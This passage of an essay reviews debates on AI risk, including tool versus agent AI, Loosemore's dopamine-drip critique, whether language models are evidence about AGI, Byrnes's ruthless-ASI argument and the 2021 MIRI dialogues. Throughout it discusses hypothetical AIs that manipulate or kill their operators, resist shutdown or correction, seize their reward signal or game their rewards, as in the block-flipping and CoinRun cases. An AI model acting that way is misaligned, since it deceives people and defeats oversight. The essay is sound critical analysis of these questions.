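Yudkowsky replied later in 2012, disputing the other steps. Google Maps doesn't check every route, and no program could check every action open to a government or a drug company. A program has to use shortcuts, so its recommendation depends on which plans it can easily find as well as on how it scores them. Finding very good plans may also require original research. For example, computer scientists needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to show that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves. A tool that could do better on problems like that would have to invent methods and write its own programs, which is much more than looking up a route requires.

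He also thought that reporting was harder than it sounds. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. Somebody has to decide what the program should leave out, and a rule for choosing explanations can go wrong in the same way as a rule for choosing actions. Suppose a program picks whichever forecast is most likely to come true after people have read it. For a sound bank, "this bank is sound" might come true 90% of the time, and "this bank will fail on Friday" 99% of the time, because depositors who read the second forecast would rush to withdraw their money. The program would therefore announce that the bank will fail.

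But Karnofsky's program doesn't choose its reports this way. It calculates an answer from fixed data and displays it, and he had said explicitly that neither step includes an instruction to maximise anything through the display. The bank example is therefore an objection only if the program has to consider how readers will react in order to summarise a very complicated plan usefully. That is a design question, and the two of them could have made progress on it by writing out the reporting step in more detail.

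In the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one reader proposed that the institute try to prove that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. A defender of the institute declined, saying that the claim was false. The defender claimed only that an advanced tool going wrong looks much like an agent going wrong, and that getting the mathematics right isn't much easier for a tool. The defender thus conceded that the institute had no general proof that tools must be agents. The remaining claim, about relative difficulty, is hard to assess without at least one worked-out design of each kind.

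Karnofsky's sketch was specific enough to criticise but not to run as a program. Tallinn and Yudkowsky could point to the steps they distrusted and give reasons, and Yudkowsky named four parts whose workings nobody had explained. He offered to show a neutral judge what would go wrong with any design written out in mathematics. The offer was useful, but it required the other side to write the design. The closest thing to a specification on Yudkowsky's side was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It was precise enough for critics to argue from its equations that it would seize control of its own reward signal. But because AIXI defines an agent, it couldn't show that tools would fail.

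Language models have since provided evidence for both of them. The models answered difficult questions for years before companies let them do much else, which supports Karnofsky's claim that broad ability doesn't have to come with independent action. But his program kept the calculation separate from the report, so a user could inspect the scores. A language model uses the same network to work out the answer and put it into words, and it keeps no list of scored actions to inspect.

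Developers also add the loop that Tallinn described. A simple program prompts the model for the next action, carries it out, returns the result to the model and repeats. Karnofsky had expected that only a greedy or reckless programmer would release an AGI as an agent. A system administrator who commented on his post made a more accurate forecast, based on ordinary office work. The administrator would write a program that answered a question, check it until it was reliable, and then let it act with as little human input as possible. Yudkowsky had made a similar point with cars, which correct a skid without the driver's permission. So the institute's argument did assume a design that AI developers could have avoided, but they had strong commercial reasons to use it.

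### The nanny with the dopamine drip

A second critic, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, proposed a machine that thinks differently, whereas Karnofsky had only proposed one that doesn't act. Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) examines a scenario that the psychologist Gary Marcus had described in the *New Yorker*. Programmers tell an all-powerful computer to maximise human pleasure. It puts everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward, and continues despite their protests.

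Loosemore thought this story contradicted itself. Most of us would think a person insane for proposing the drip as the route to universal happiness, yet the machine in the story is supposed to be superintelligent. Bill Hibbard had made the same objection to Yudkowsky in 2006, about an AI that learns to value smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. Hibbard asked how a machine could be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a picture from a person.

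According to Loosemore, the story seems plausible only to people who picture a particular design, which he called Canonical Logical AI. Its knowledge consists of symbols with clear meanings, joined by logic into statements about the world. Its goals are also statements, and it picks the actions that score highest against them. Loosemore said that people who imagine such a machine also give it a Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which means that once it reaches a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, whatever the evidence.

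A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning was fallible. Its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. Loosemore argued that it couldn't know this and also obey the Doctrine. He expected it to notice the conflict and redesign itself.

It would turn itself into what he called a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, which works more like a neural network. Many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, and no single constraint decides the result. A host seating wedding guests does something similar by moving people around until the complaints are as few and mild as possible.

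A crude sum shows why Loosemore thought such a system safer, though the system itself wouldn't calculate an explicit score. Suppose that "people show signs of pleasure" has a weight of 10. The drip satisfies it but breaks 1,000 other constraints, each with a weight of 0.1, such as "people should be able to refuse treatment." The objections add up to 100, so the system drops the plan. Loosemore noted that nobody had built a logical AI with human-level abilities, whereas about seven billion people were working examples of the swarm kind.

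### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

The main reply is that the machine in the scenario makes no mistake about what people want. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion of Loosemore's paper, one commenter agrees that the Doctrine is crazy but denies that Yudkowsky believed it. The AI would listen to the protests, understand them and correct its beliefs, so it would know that its programmers regretted the goal they had given it. But they had built it to pursue that goal, not to do what they wanted, so knowing this wouldn't change what it did.

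Another commenter suggests that "goal infallibility" would be a better name for the Doctrine. Suppose that programmers build the nanny to bring people's brain chemistry as close as possible to a recorded state. It can doubt its measurements, plans and logic, and accept corrections to all of them. An argument about true happiness or human rights would still give it no reason to stop, because its goal doesn't mention either.

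This answers the charge of contradiction. "My reasoning may be wrong" is a belief about the world that conflicts with "my reasoning is always right", but not with a disposition to produce a certain brain state. Loosemore replied that the name didn't matter. He had meant a machine that knows its plan is catastrophic and the result of bad programming, but carries it out anyway. He also reported that at the workshop where he presented the paper, Omohundro had accepted that the Doctrine was implicit in the AIs they were discussing.

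A third commenter pointed out that Loosemore was using two definitions, one of a machine that does something stupid because it can't doubt its conclusions, and another of a machine that sees the stupidity and does it anyway. Only the first contradicts itself. When pressed, Loosemore agreed that some planning methods would produce the behaviour in the stories, but argued that a machine built on them would behave so erratically throughout its development that it would never learn enough to outwit humanity. This hypothesis is reasonable but much weaker than the claim that the scenarios are incoherent. It also depends on whether pursuing a bad goal makes a machine bad at learning, and a machine with a bad goal and accurate beliefs might learn very well.

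The critics' case also had a weak point. When one of them said that an AI doesn't expect its goals to be mistaken, another participant asked "Which AI?" and complained that people were treating something that depends on architecture as a universal truth. The critic answered that the claim was no more controversial than saying that programs execute their code. But a program that revises its goals after a conversation is also executing its code. Executing code is also different from pursuing a goal, since we don't conclude that a paperclip-making machine wanted to crash when it crashes. So a fixed goal that is separate from the machine's growing understanding is an extra assumption about design, and Loosemore was right to point it out.

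The other main reply was that the drip is only an illustration. Designers could presumably prevent that particular disaster, but there may be a great many ways to go wrong, and nobody can list them all in advance. Loosemore had already objected to one form of this reply on LessWrong, where he posted a longer version of the paper. He said the scenarios were supposed to show that an AI would go wrong even if its programmers meant well and tried hard, so it would be a bait-and-switch to answer a proposed fix by saying that programmers might not use it. This objection is fair, but it doesn't answer somebody who grants the fix and expects a different failure. That person still has to give some reason to think that the failures are numerous and hard to notice.

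Loosemore's general fix was checking code that would compare the AI's plans with what people said they wanted. If a plan would force something on people, the AI would ask a sample of them how they felt about it. One critic answered that this moved the difficulty to defining "force". People can manipulate each other using only text, and an AI's concept of coercion might match ours on every example tried so far and differ on the next. Loosemore said that a system of many weak constraints would automatically count manipulation as coercion, because the two ideas share so many features.

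Nobody could test that answer. Loosemore said he had kept most of his design unpublished because the mechanisms that made it safe would also make it very powerful. He referred readers to published work on neural networks from the 1980s, which explains weak constraints but doesn't describe a motivation system for an AGI. His motive may have been responsible, but he was asking critics to give up a general worry because of a design they couldn't examine. He had criticised them for making confident claims about machines with no working examples. His own claim that swarm systems would be stable had the same defect, unless people count as examples, and people aren't always stable.

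Modern AI is closer to his preferred design than to the logical one, and it supports part of his case. Language models usually interpret requests in context, as GPT-4o did when it refused to give people tumours to cure cancer faster. But the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was also a neural network, and it went wrong even though it had no logical statements or doctrine about its own reasoning. So replacing logic with a network makes crude literalism less likely, but doesn't determine which goal the network will learn.

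### Do language models belong to the class?

Once language models were widely used and appeared fairly docile, the charge changed. Optimists said that the old arguments described machines unlike the ones companies were building. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis (2023) agreed, but concluded that current systems therefore provide almost no evidence about the machines in the arguments. Those machines can model the world as people do and secretly plan to change it, but they have greater power and different values. The optimists' evidence concerns whatever current training methods produce. Both are called "AI", and Ruthenis compared drawing conclusions about one from the other to studying gorilla brains to learn how to win a debate against a philosopher.

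On this view, if language models can't plot, that shows only that they aren't AGIs, so AGIs might still be able to plot. Ruthenis expected language models to remain safe even at a thousand times their size if developers kept the same training setup. But Ruthenis thought the limit that kept them safe would also keep them from making outstanding scientific discoveries or inventing whole new fields by themselves. AI companies would eventually remove that limit, perhaps with a change that looked minor, and might go on trusting safety results that no longer applied.

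One critic answered that the older arguments described systems that have never existed and may never exist. Ruthenis said that these arguments generalise from humans, the only generally intelligent systems we know. The critic replied that people also tend to care about others and not to destroy the world, so a different generalisation from humans gives the opposite result. An analogy is trustworthy only if the same mechanism operates in both cases. For example, an electrical circuit can simulate a spring because similar equations govern both. Nobody had identified a mechanism shared by human brains and future AIs that would make both scheme.

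This objection seems right about the analogy, but it doesn't make language models a good guide to every later system. How much we can learn from them about AGI depends on how likely AGI is to resemble them. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 60% chance that AGI would be dangerous, but the good behaviour of language models would lower this to 20% if AGI turned out to be the same kind of system. Their overall estimate falls to 40% if there is an even chance that AGI will be that kind of system, but only to 56% if the chance is one in ten. The phrase "nearly no data" is accurate only for people who are already confident that language models won't lead to AGI.

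In the comments, Ruthenis conceded that the title might have been overstated. One commenter thought that careful experiments on current models could provide significant data, and described a kind of AI that Ruthenis's two classes leave out. A language model makes one pass through its network for each small piece of text it produces, and it might be unable to plan anything complicated within a single pass. It could still reason at length in writing and become good enough to automate research, while people read its plans. The commenter put the chance of this at around 15%, and another commenter thought it was much higher.

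### Byrnes names an architecture

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) is more definite about which AI he means. He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to lie and steal whenever that benefits it, unless somebody makes a technical breakthrough first. He agrees that it would be very strange to expect this of a random mind, but says he is talking about one family of algorithms.

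The family is actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning, which Byrnes thinks resembles the human brain in the respects that matter for safety. One part of the system predicts the results of possible actions. Another, the critic, estimates how good each result would be, and the actor learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. Designers build such systems to find whatever scores well. Byrnes therefore expects them to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", because an undetected lie doesn't lower their score.

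Small systems provide evidence for this. Byrnes cites a collection of cases that DeepMind published in 2020. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The example shows that the algorithm exploits gaps in a reward, but not that a more capable system would have no other motives. Humans are Byrnes's own counterexample, since he thinks our brains run the same kind of algorithm. He attributes our kindness to social instincts that evolution added, and says nobody yet knows how to add an equivalent to an AI.

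So far, engineers can tell from a system's design whether the claim applies to it. Byrnes then extends the claim. He asks how any AI could found a company and run it for years, or invent a new science. Random actions would never succeed, so something must explain how the AI finds good ones. He sees only two serious explanations. One is consequentialism, which here means choosing actions by their predicted outcomes, not the ethical theory. The other is imitation of people, which he thinks gives today's language models nearly all their abilities and makes them about as ruthless as the people they imitate.

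Byrnes argues that imitation can't produce superintelligence, because it can't go far beyond what humans have already written. He concludes that either language models will stay limited and a different kind of AI will overtake them, or somebody will modify them to rely on consequentialism. He expects ruthlessness in both cases. The second half of his argument therefore again covers any AI that can do a certain task, whatever its design, and it depends on the premise that there are only two ways to do the task.

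A commenter asked where the argument for that premise was. Byrnes answered that conventional programming is a third way, though not one that leads to superintelligence, and that he would probably have heard of any other promising approach. His not having heard of one should carry less weight than a proof that none exists. Another commenter proposed a mixture, in which an AI, like a good scientist or entrepreneur, pursues goals over long periods but keeps a decent character, which it learned from human writing. The commenter thought this was more than 50% likely to work for AGI.

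Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asked whether they could invent new sciences, as humans did without outside help. They would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and they would need some way to select which ideas to keep. If they kept the ideas that worked, then over the centuries those ideas would replace what the models had learned from people, including their decency. Byrnes complained that optimists assume somebody will solve continual learning but never say how, which lets them skip the step where he thinks the danger comes in.

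Here Byrnes, who was making the general argument, was also the one demanding a concrete model. The demand was somewhat fair, because whether decency survives depends on how the new learning works, and "somehow" doesn't explain that. One commenter was more definite and proposed interspersing the new learning with further training in good character. Byrnes thought that this would stop working as the model drifted away from human text, because the training relies on the model having learned from people that those who promise honesty usually try to be honest. But the box isn't a specified design either. Byrnes doesn't believe that language models could do what it requires, so he and his critics were arguing about the character of a system that none of them had described.

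### Drawing the boundary before or after the evidence

People sometimes limit a general argument to certain systems to make it more precise, and sometimes to protect it from evidence against it. Suppose a doctor says a drug cures headaches, and a trial finds that it mostly doesn't. The doctor then says it was only ever meant for migraines. This could be true, and a new trial could confirm it, as long as other doctors can diagnose a migraine before they give the drug. But if "migraine" just means a headache that the drug cures, no trial could disprove the revised claim, and it would be useless to patients.

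The early writers set some limits in advance. In 2008, long before today's chatbots, Omohundro's definition restricted the claim to systems with goals. But nothing in the early arguments exempted neural networks, and Yudkowsky's story about smiling faces centred on one. Anyone who now says the arguments never applied to trained networks is narrowing them after the fact.

Ruthenis drew the boundary after language models had turned out fairly docile, which is a reason for some suspicion. The boundary depends on whether a system can plot, and researchers can test that separately from whether it does. However, Ruthenis defined the class by its likeness to human intelligence, "whatever this really means", which leaves room to exclude a well-behaved system later. Ruthenis also predicted that language models would make no great discoveries, so the position is more than a retreat.

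That prediction has fared badly. Language models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, although they have not founded whole sciences on their own. Ruthenis could fairly reply that developers changed the training setup and now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2023. But in that case the new models at least partly belong to the class that the old arguments cover, and their behaviour, good or bad, is evidence about that class.

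The same results raise a difficulty for Byrnes, who wrote in February 2026 that reinforcement learning contributed little to what language models can do. If imitation alone produced the new proofs, it can take models further beyond human writing than he allowed. If reinforcement learning produced them, his argument implies that models should become more ruthless as they owe more of their abilities to it. A commenter asked whether he would change his mind if that didn't happen. Byrnes answered that what matters is whether reinforcement learning has made the influence of human text irrelevant, not how much computing power was spent on it. He described some results that would confuse him, but said this was weaker than changing his mind. There is not yet an agreed way to measure how much of a model's ability comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning, so he and his critics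 could look at the same well-behaved model and disagree about whether it tested his argument.

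## The 2021 dialogues: advance predictions and concrete stories

In autumn 2021, Yudkowsky defended an older version of Byrnes's claim that an AI able to run a company for years must choose its actions by their outcomes. He did so in a series of text chats that MIRI hosted and published almost uncut. In September, Ngo pressed him to show that his concepts could predict anything. In November, Yudkowsky pressed Rohin Shah, a researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, to say what a safe and useful AI would do, and Shah asked for the same kind of detail about the disasters Yudkowsky predicted.

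### Dangerous work, whatever does it

When Ngo and Yudkowsky first talked, on 5 and 8 September, Yudkowsky began by predicting that between three months and two years after the first AGI, so many people would have the technology that one of them would destroy the world with it. He thought the first developers would have to use their AGI to prevent this, in what he called a pivotal act. His stand-in example, which he said he didn't plan to carry out, was to build tiny self-copying machines that melt the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on.

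Ngo hoped that an AI could help on this scale, perhaps by doing research on AI safety, without being much of an agent. Developers might train it to understand the world and answer questions, but never to pursue goals over long periods.

Yudkowsky answered that the danger lies in the work itself, whatever kind of system does it. A plan that reliably changes the world has to come from consequentialism, which he described as a search for an action whose result gets a high score. Reality is complicated, so reaching even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour. A bureaucracy that tried to produce this behaviour from regulations alone would need an unmanageable number of them, each giving the right response to one observation. A hunter-gatherer doesn't need such rules because they can work out what will lead to food.

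He also imagined a broken time machine that only emits signals that lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind, but if some signal would lead to the deaths of the people about to switch it off, and so to more paperclips, it may well emit that signal. The danger comes from a fact about the world, namely which signals lead to paperclips.

Looking inside a system may not reveal this kind of steering. A cat's brain may have no part that searches through ways to catch a mouse. But whenever the cat misses, small adjustments occur all over its brain, and later they combine into movements that catch a mouse. Similarly, a neural network could steer towards outcomes even if an engineer found no planning module in it.

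Ngo then described a planner that considers only hypothetical situations and writes its plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky granted that this design was coherent and might be somewhat safer, but he objected that anyone could give it a description of the real situation, which would make it the dangerous planner with no internal change. He compared asking for a non-consequentialist planner to asking for "nonwet water". A one-line program can safely print an instruction to save the world, but only because it has done none of the work of finding a plan.

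Ngo asked whether training could get a planner to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs such machines and spends 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators is lethal.

Ngo summarised Yudkowsky as saying that an AI that solves such problems "will need to" search in a very general way. Yudkowsky replied that he thought very little was necessary across all possible designs, and that his claim was about the first AGI people are likely to build. As an analogy, he said that somebody could in principle build an AI that can drive red cars and not blue ones, but the first good driver of red cars that training finds will almost certainly be able to drive blue ones too. Hard problems break down into many smaller ones, and he expected training to find one coherent way of thinking that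 helps with all of them before it finds a separate trick for each.

His argument therefore has two parts, which need different support. The first is that a good plan for changing the world depends on the consequences of actions. This is close to true by definition and applies to every design, including time machines. The second is that the earliest AI able to make such plans will also be able and inclined to outwit its operators. This is a claim about what training finds first, so no definition can establish it. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI could plausibly become superhuman at proving formal theorems without pursuing goals in the world, so the famous theorems that AI has proved since then don't count against him.

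### Ngo asks for predictions

On 14 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky turned to expected utility theory, a formal theory related to consequentialism. An agent that follows it scores each outcome by how much it wants that outcome, multiplies the score by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. For example, a 30% chance of something worth 10 beats a certainty of something worth 2. Ngo asked what successful predictions people had made with this theory. He wanted advance predictions, meaning ones that people had derived from the theory and stated before making the observations that tested them.

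Yudkowsky said that expected utility theory didn't have many advance predictions, because people had already noticed most of what it predicts. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which explains mental traits by how they helped our ancestors to reproduce. That theory predicts that people will enjoy orgasms. According to Yudkowsky, no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, even though a sceptic will call it common sense. If evolution hadn't shaped our minds, we might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, and that they will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money.

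Ngo objected that any theory can predict what we already know. Yudkowsky replied that this is true only if people derive the predictions incorrectly, since theories don't all fit the past equally well. Ngo answered that whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions correctly was what they were arguing about. I think this is a good answer. Many people have checked the short step from evolution to enjoying sex, but the step from "people want things" to "a trained AI will resist correction" is much longer, and familiar facts about people don't test it. Ngo added that clever people have often overestimated how well a beautiful theory fits the data they already had, and that advance predictions are nearly the only reliable protection against this.

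Yudkowsky next argued that there are only two major data points about general optimisation, natural selection and human beings. He said we can either reason as carefully as possible about what theories imply for those two, or profess humility and then make forecasts from some other theory that we never state. Ngo thought that the shortage of data made the lack of successful predictions more worrying. Both points are sound and compatible, since having little data is a reason both to use what we have and not to be very confident.

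Yudkowsky partly agreed. If this were thermodynamics, he said, he would tell people that they couldn't build their perpetual motion machine, and there would be no debate. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north. It would be silly to stand still and apologise for having no map, but also a mistake to walk as confidently as if he had one.

Yudkowsky's comparison is more modest than his reputation suggests, but the odds he gave were less modest. Earlier that day, Ngo had asked whether the chance that a "miracle" would save humanity was more or less than 10%, and Yudkowsky had said less, partly because people were so unprepared to take advantage of one. In a later conversation, they discussed whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. He couldn't think of any in particular, and said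 that his model of the future wasn't supposed to provide them except in rare cases.

A bacterial cell needs many substances and can often turn one into another. A commenter on the September exchange predicts that we can assign each substance a value so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its products. Suppose a cell can turn A into B and B back into A, and each step uses energy worth e. For the first reaction to be worth running, B must be worth at least A + e. For the second, A must be worth at least B + e. Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2e, which is impossible if energy is worth anything, so the cell should shut down one of the reactions.

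If a cell ran both anyway, the commenter would expect biologists to find a hidden use for the waste, such as keeping a concentration steady. Another commenter complained that this made the theory sound impossible to refute. The first replied that it would count heavily against the theory if biologists looked for a hidden use and found none. The prediction is therefore testable, and it shows that Ngo's request wasn't unreasonable. But its success would mainly support the idea that evolution makes cells efficient. We would still need another argument to tell whether a trained network will let people switch it off.

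### Tools, theories and metaphors

The argument continued in written comments, reproduced in the log of the conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought that Ngo was treating two very different kinds of idea alike. Newton's theory of gravity is an empirical theory, which could have been false, and it gained support when astronomers used it to predict the existence of Neptune. Probability theory is a logical tool. When Yudkowsky had asked for a novel prediction from probability theory, Ngo had suggested applications of the central limit theorem, the result that, roughly, the average of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. But mathematicians established that theorem by proof, not by observation.

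According to Yudkowsky, the right question about an abstract tool is how we know that some real thing resembles the abstraction. He imagined people asking Newton to prove that calculus was powerful by showing them a valuable object it had produced, instead of asking how his calculations applied to the planets. In his view, these people would have lost track of the actual reasoning.

Ngo replied that he first had to ask whether the abstraction made sense at all. He didn't have it in his head as Yudkowsky did, so hearing Yudkowsky say that something followed from consequentialism was like hearing the investor George Soros say that something follows from his theory of reflexivity, or hearing a complexity theorist appeal to self-organisation. Ngo worried that, outside special cases, those theories aren't defined well enough to predict anything reliably. He thought a full explanation of consequentialism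 would be the best remedy. Since that was hard to give, he had asked for impressive advance predictions instead, because they help to distinguish crisp concepts from evocative metaphors. He compared this to asking people to bet.

He thought calculus didn't need such a test, because its application to the planets is defined clearly enough to leave little room for confusion. He put the theory of evolution about halfway between probability and Newton. It is partly a new abstraction and partly a new fact about the world, and people easily become confused when they extend it to things like cultures.

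Yudkowsky was right about tools, since nobody would give up addition because of a failed forecast. But people can trust probability theory because its axioms are short and anybody can check what follows from them. Expected utility theory also has axioms, though the consequentialism in his argument is broader, and he had complained in September that people mistook the formal version for the broader idea.

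Ngo's attempts to find an exception showed how broadly Yudkowsky applied the idea of consequentialism. Ngo described an agent that turns down money out of a sense of honour. Yudkowsky said that either honour helps the agent reach some outcome, or optimising for other outcomes wouldn't produce it. Ngo then mentioned the instinct not to kill, which evolution produced but people don't experience as a means to anything. Yudkowsky answered that such people are consequentialists who fail to notice their own structure. He had also said that the only alternative to steering towards preferred outcomes is to lie on the ground and twitch at random.

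By that standard, a beaver building a dam is a consequentialist, and perhaps a thermostat is too. A concept this broad covers every capable AI, but it doesn't distinguish the ones that would fight their operators. That would take a narrower concept, which the dialogues never quite define. Yudkowsky thought people would learn to recognise consequentialism by working through enough examples, as children learn that 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 are the same for any objects. He admitted he didn't know which exercises to give them. He may have been right, but other people still can't tell whether someone has learned to recognise a real pattern or just sees it everywhere.

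Ngo's test is meant to make that distinction, but it is imperfect. A crisp concept may yield few surprising predictions, and a shrewd investor can forecast well while believing a vague theory. A more direct test would be to ask several people who say they understand consequentialism to rate separately how consequentialist each of several unfamiliar systems is. If their ratings differed widely, the concept would not be ready to support a confident forecast, even if predictions based on it had come true.

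### Which way do details point?

Yudkowsky also thought that people could correct for what they didn't know. He told Ngo that anyone who doesn't understand what proving theorems has in common with manipulating people will overestimate how easy it is to get one ability without the other. Ngo replied that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, because we tend to lump different abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of somebody who doesn't know about eyes and ears and so assumes that anything that can see can also hear.

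In the later conversation, Yudkowsky suggested that learning specific facts about intelligence would often shift people's views in a predictable direction. For example, some researchers estimate the computing power an AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain. He thought that knowing almost anything specific about how either the brain or an AGI works would make this comparison less convincing.

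Ngo gave a counterexample from his own experience, in which learning more detail had moved him away from Yudkowsky's view. Humans had rapidly pulled ahead of other animals, and he had once found this a fairly compelling reason to expect something similar from AI. After studying how humans diverged from chimpanzees, he came to think that part of the cause was a sudden shift to learning from culture. He expected no such shift when developers train an AI, because human culture is already there to learn from.

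Yudkowsky replied that AI has other advantages, such as being able to run on more and more hardware, which brains can't do. Ngo said he had looked into this too and found that it was difficult to improve a trained network's performance by giving it more computing power when it runs. Yudkowsky answered that this was a reason to expect somebody to invent a better kind of network.

He was right about that. Developers have since trained language models to reason at length before they answer, and these models often do better with more computing power. But this doesn't show that the general rule is right. The details supported Ngo's view in 2021 and Yudkowsky's a few years later, and neither could have worked this out just by noting that he was missing some details.

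Yudkowsky also left details out because publishing a correct theory of how to build AGI would be dangerous, and any argument based on an incorrect one would be unsound. Loosemore had also kept most of his design secret. The dilemma is real, but it doesn't make a theory more convincing to people who haven't seen it.

### What would a helpful AI actually do?

On 6 November, Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about AGI optimists, telling Shah that they stay abstract because any concrete plan would look obviously wrong. Someone might hope for "an AGI that just helps humans". When asked how powerful it is, they imagine it handing over complete recipes for building molecular machines, and say it is powerful enough to save the world. When asked whether it is safe, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint, and say it is very safe. No single system is both, but the vague description lets them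 switch between the two imagined systems without noticing.

Yudkowsky took the remedy from the physicist Richard Feynman, who once sat in on a class discussing "essential objects" and asked whether a brick was one. The students all gave different answers. Yudkowsky similarly asked what it would look like, concretely, for a safely narrow AI to help with alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people want.

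Shah denied that this described his thinking, and said that he saw the same lack of detail in stories of doom. He accepted the part in which a hostile AI designs a deadly pathogen, but said the stories didn't explain how people built the superintelligence or why it turned out hostile. This complaint is significant because Yudkowsky's example of useful detail, megabytes of instructions for laying trillions of atoms in place, came from a part of the story that Shah already accepted.

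Shah then offered three examples of AI helping with alignment research:

1. An AI inspects another network, experiments on it, and gives its parts names that people can understand. A name might be a short phrase, a picture or a paragraph.
2. An AI goes further and works out how those parts interact, then rewrites the network as a readable program in an ordinary programming language, such as Python.
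3. An AI searches for inputs that would make another system do something people would rate as bad. Developers can train the system on those inputs, or use them to test whether other safety methods have worked.

Yudkowsky called these clever tricks for translating huge tables of numbers into human language, and said he could think of any number of them himself. If he could test 60 and the usual 5% worked, he would have three successes, but he would still expect the world to end. He said better tools would provide stronger evidence that an AI was planning to kill people, but wouldn't show anyone how to build an AI that wasn't. Shah pointed out that the third example does involve changing the system.

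Yudkowsky now distinguished three things that "AI helping with alignment" might mean. The first was a brilliant AI that tells us how to build a safe superintelligence, which he thought would be powerful but deadly. The second was help with reading the literature, which is safe but too weak to matter. The third was tricks like Shah's. Shah said that he had meant the tricks all along, and that he still disagreed about how much they would help. Yudkowsky's question was useful, but his diagnosis was wrong in this case, because Shah had been concrete and was no less optimistic for it.

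People have since done some of what Shah listed. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, though most of the descriptions were poor. Developers also regularly use AI models to look for prompts that make other models misbehave, and train on what they find. Shah's second example is the furthest from reality. Researchers can trace parts of how a language model reaches a particular answer, but nobody seems to have turned a leading model into a program that a person could read. Yudkowsky had expected some of these tools to work, so these results don't show who was right about how much such tools help.

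### A scaled-up MuZero

Shah asked for a story that included how people build the superintelligence and how it goes wrong. Yudkowsky suggested a much larger version of something like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess, Go and video games without being told the rules. MuZero learned to predict the results of its moves and used those predictions to search ahead. Shah questioned the story step by step.

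| Step in the story | Shah's response |
|---|---|
| Developers train the system on video games, text, images, puzzles and simple robot tasks | Accepts it for the sake of argument |
| It learns that people affect its results and starts to manipulate them | Expects this eventually, but perhaps not so soon |
| The company sees the warning sign but can only hide the symptoms, while rivals catch up | Agrees that this would be disastrous if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks |
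| Training on human approval makes it behave in harmless tasks but not in dangerous ones | Sees no strong reason to expect either success or failure |

At the second step, Shah asked what would cause the manipulation. Yudkowsky said that a system that plays *Super Mario Bros.* has to understand the Goombas, the small enemies in its way. With enough experience of games and text, the system would learn that people produce the text, and would plan around them in the same way. Shah found this plausible.

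They mainly disagreed about the last step. Shah described training the system further after its first round of learning. It would reply to tweets and emails that a user might receive, and the user would say which replies were good. Yudkowsky said that people can do this only where the AI is too weak to fool them or do much damage, and that a world-saving task would be extremely different from anything in that training. He expected the system's ability to carry over to such a task, but not its corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to let people correct it or shut it down despite their mistakes in building it.

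Shah replied, using Yudkowsky's own comparison, that nobody would accept that a robot trained only to drive blue cars is bound to drive red ones badly. He saw no overwhelming reason for the training to fail, though he didn't claim that it would work.

One of Yudkowsky's two kinds of reason was a comparison with planning to get a laser beam across a room. The same reasoning that finds a path where fog won't scatter the beam also leads to stopping people from filling the room with fog. The other was MIRI's experience trying to describe an agent that follows something like expected utility theory and lets people shut it down, but doesn't try to make them shut it down. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, told Shah that they had wanted to show that the conflict between these requirements was only superficial, and had failed. Their failure is some evidence that corrigibility is unnatural for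 such agents. But a few failed attempts don't prove that it is impossible, and a trained network may not be much like the agents in those attempts.

Soares also argued that every task rewards good thinking, so training teaches it constantly, whereas human values are complicated and most tasks don't depend on them. Shah answered that a lot of human values are implicit in the text of the internet, and that training on people's ratings isn't very far from training on what they value. These claims are much easier to investigate than whether "powerful AI is dangerous", because researchers can vary how an AI is trained and see which of its habits persist in unfamiliar tasks.

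Shah and Yudkowsky also spent a long time discussing whether an AI could be uncertain about what people want and learn it by watching them. Shah had offered this as an example of corrigibility, and they took nearly half an hour to discover that they were using the word differently. Tallinn, who was reading along, wrote afterwards that he had learned a few things from the abstract discussion but progress had felt more tangible when they were talking about MuZero.

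### Where the stories ran out

When Shah and Yudkowsky resumed on 13 November, Shah asked which wrong goal the system would be pursuing and how its training had produced it. Yudkowsky said this was very hard to guess, just as someone who knew only that natural selection favours reproduction could hardly have predicted what humans would want. He offered to make up some "weird false specifics". Shah thought these might be interesting but probably wouldn't change his mind about how difficult alignment was. He had already granted that we might be unable to tell a good concrete story about a real danger.

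Shah seems right on both counts. An invented goal can show that a story is coherent without showing that training would produce that goal rather than a harmless one. Yudkowsky's next suggestion was more useful. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, was trying to train a system to recognise violence in GPT-3's text. If its researchers then changed the kind of text enough, they might discover what the system had learned instead of "nonviolence".

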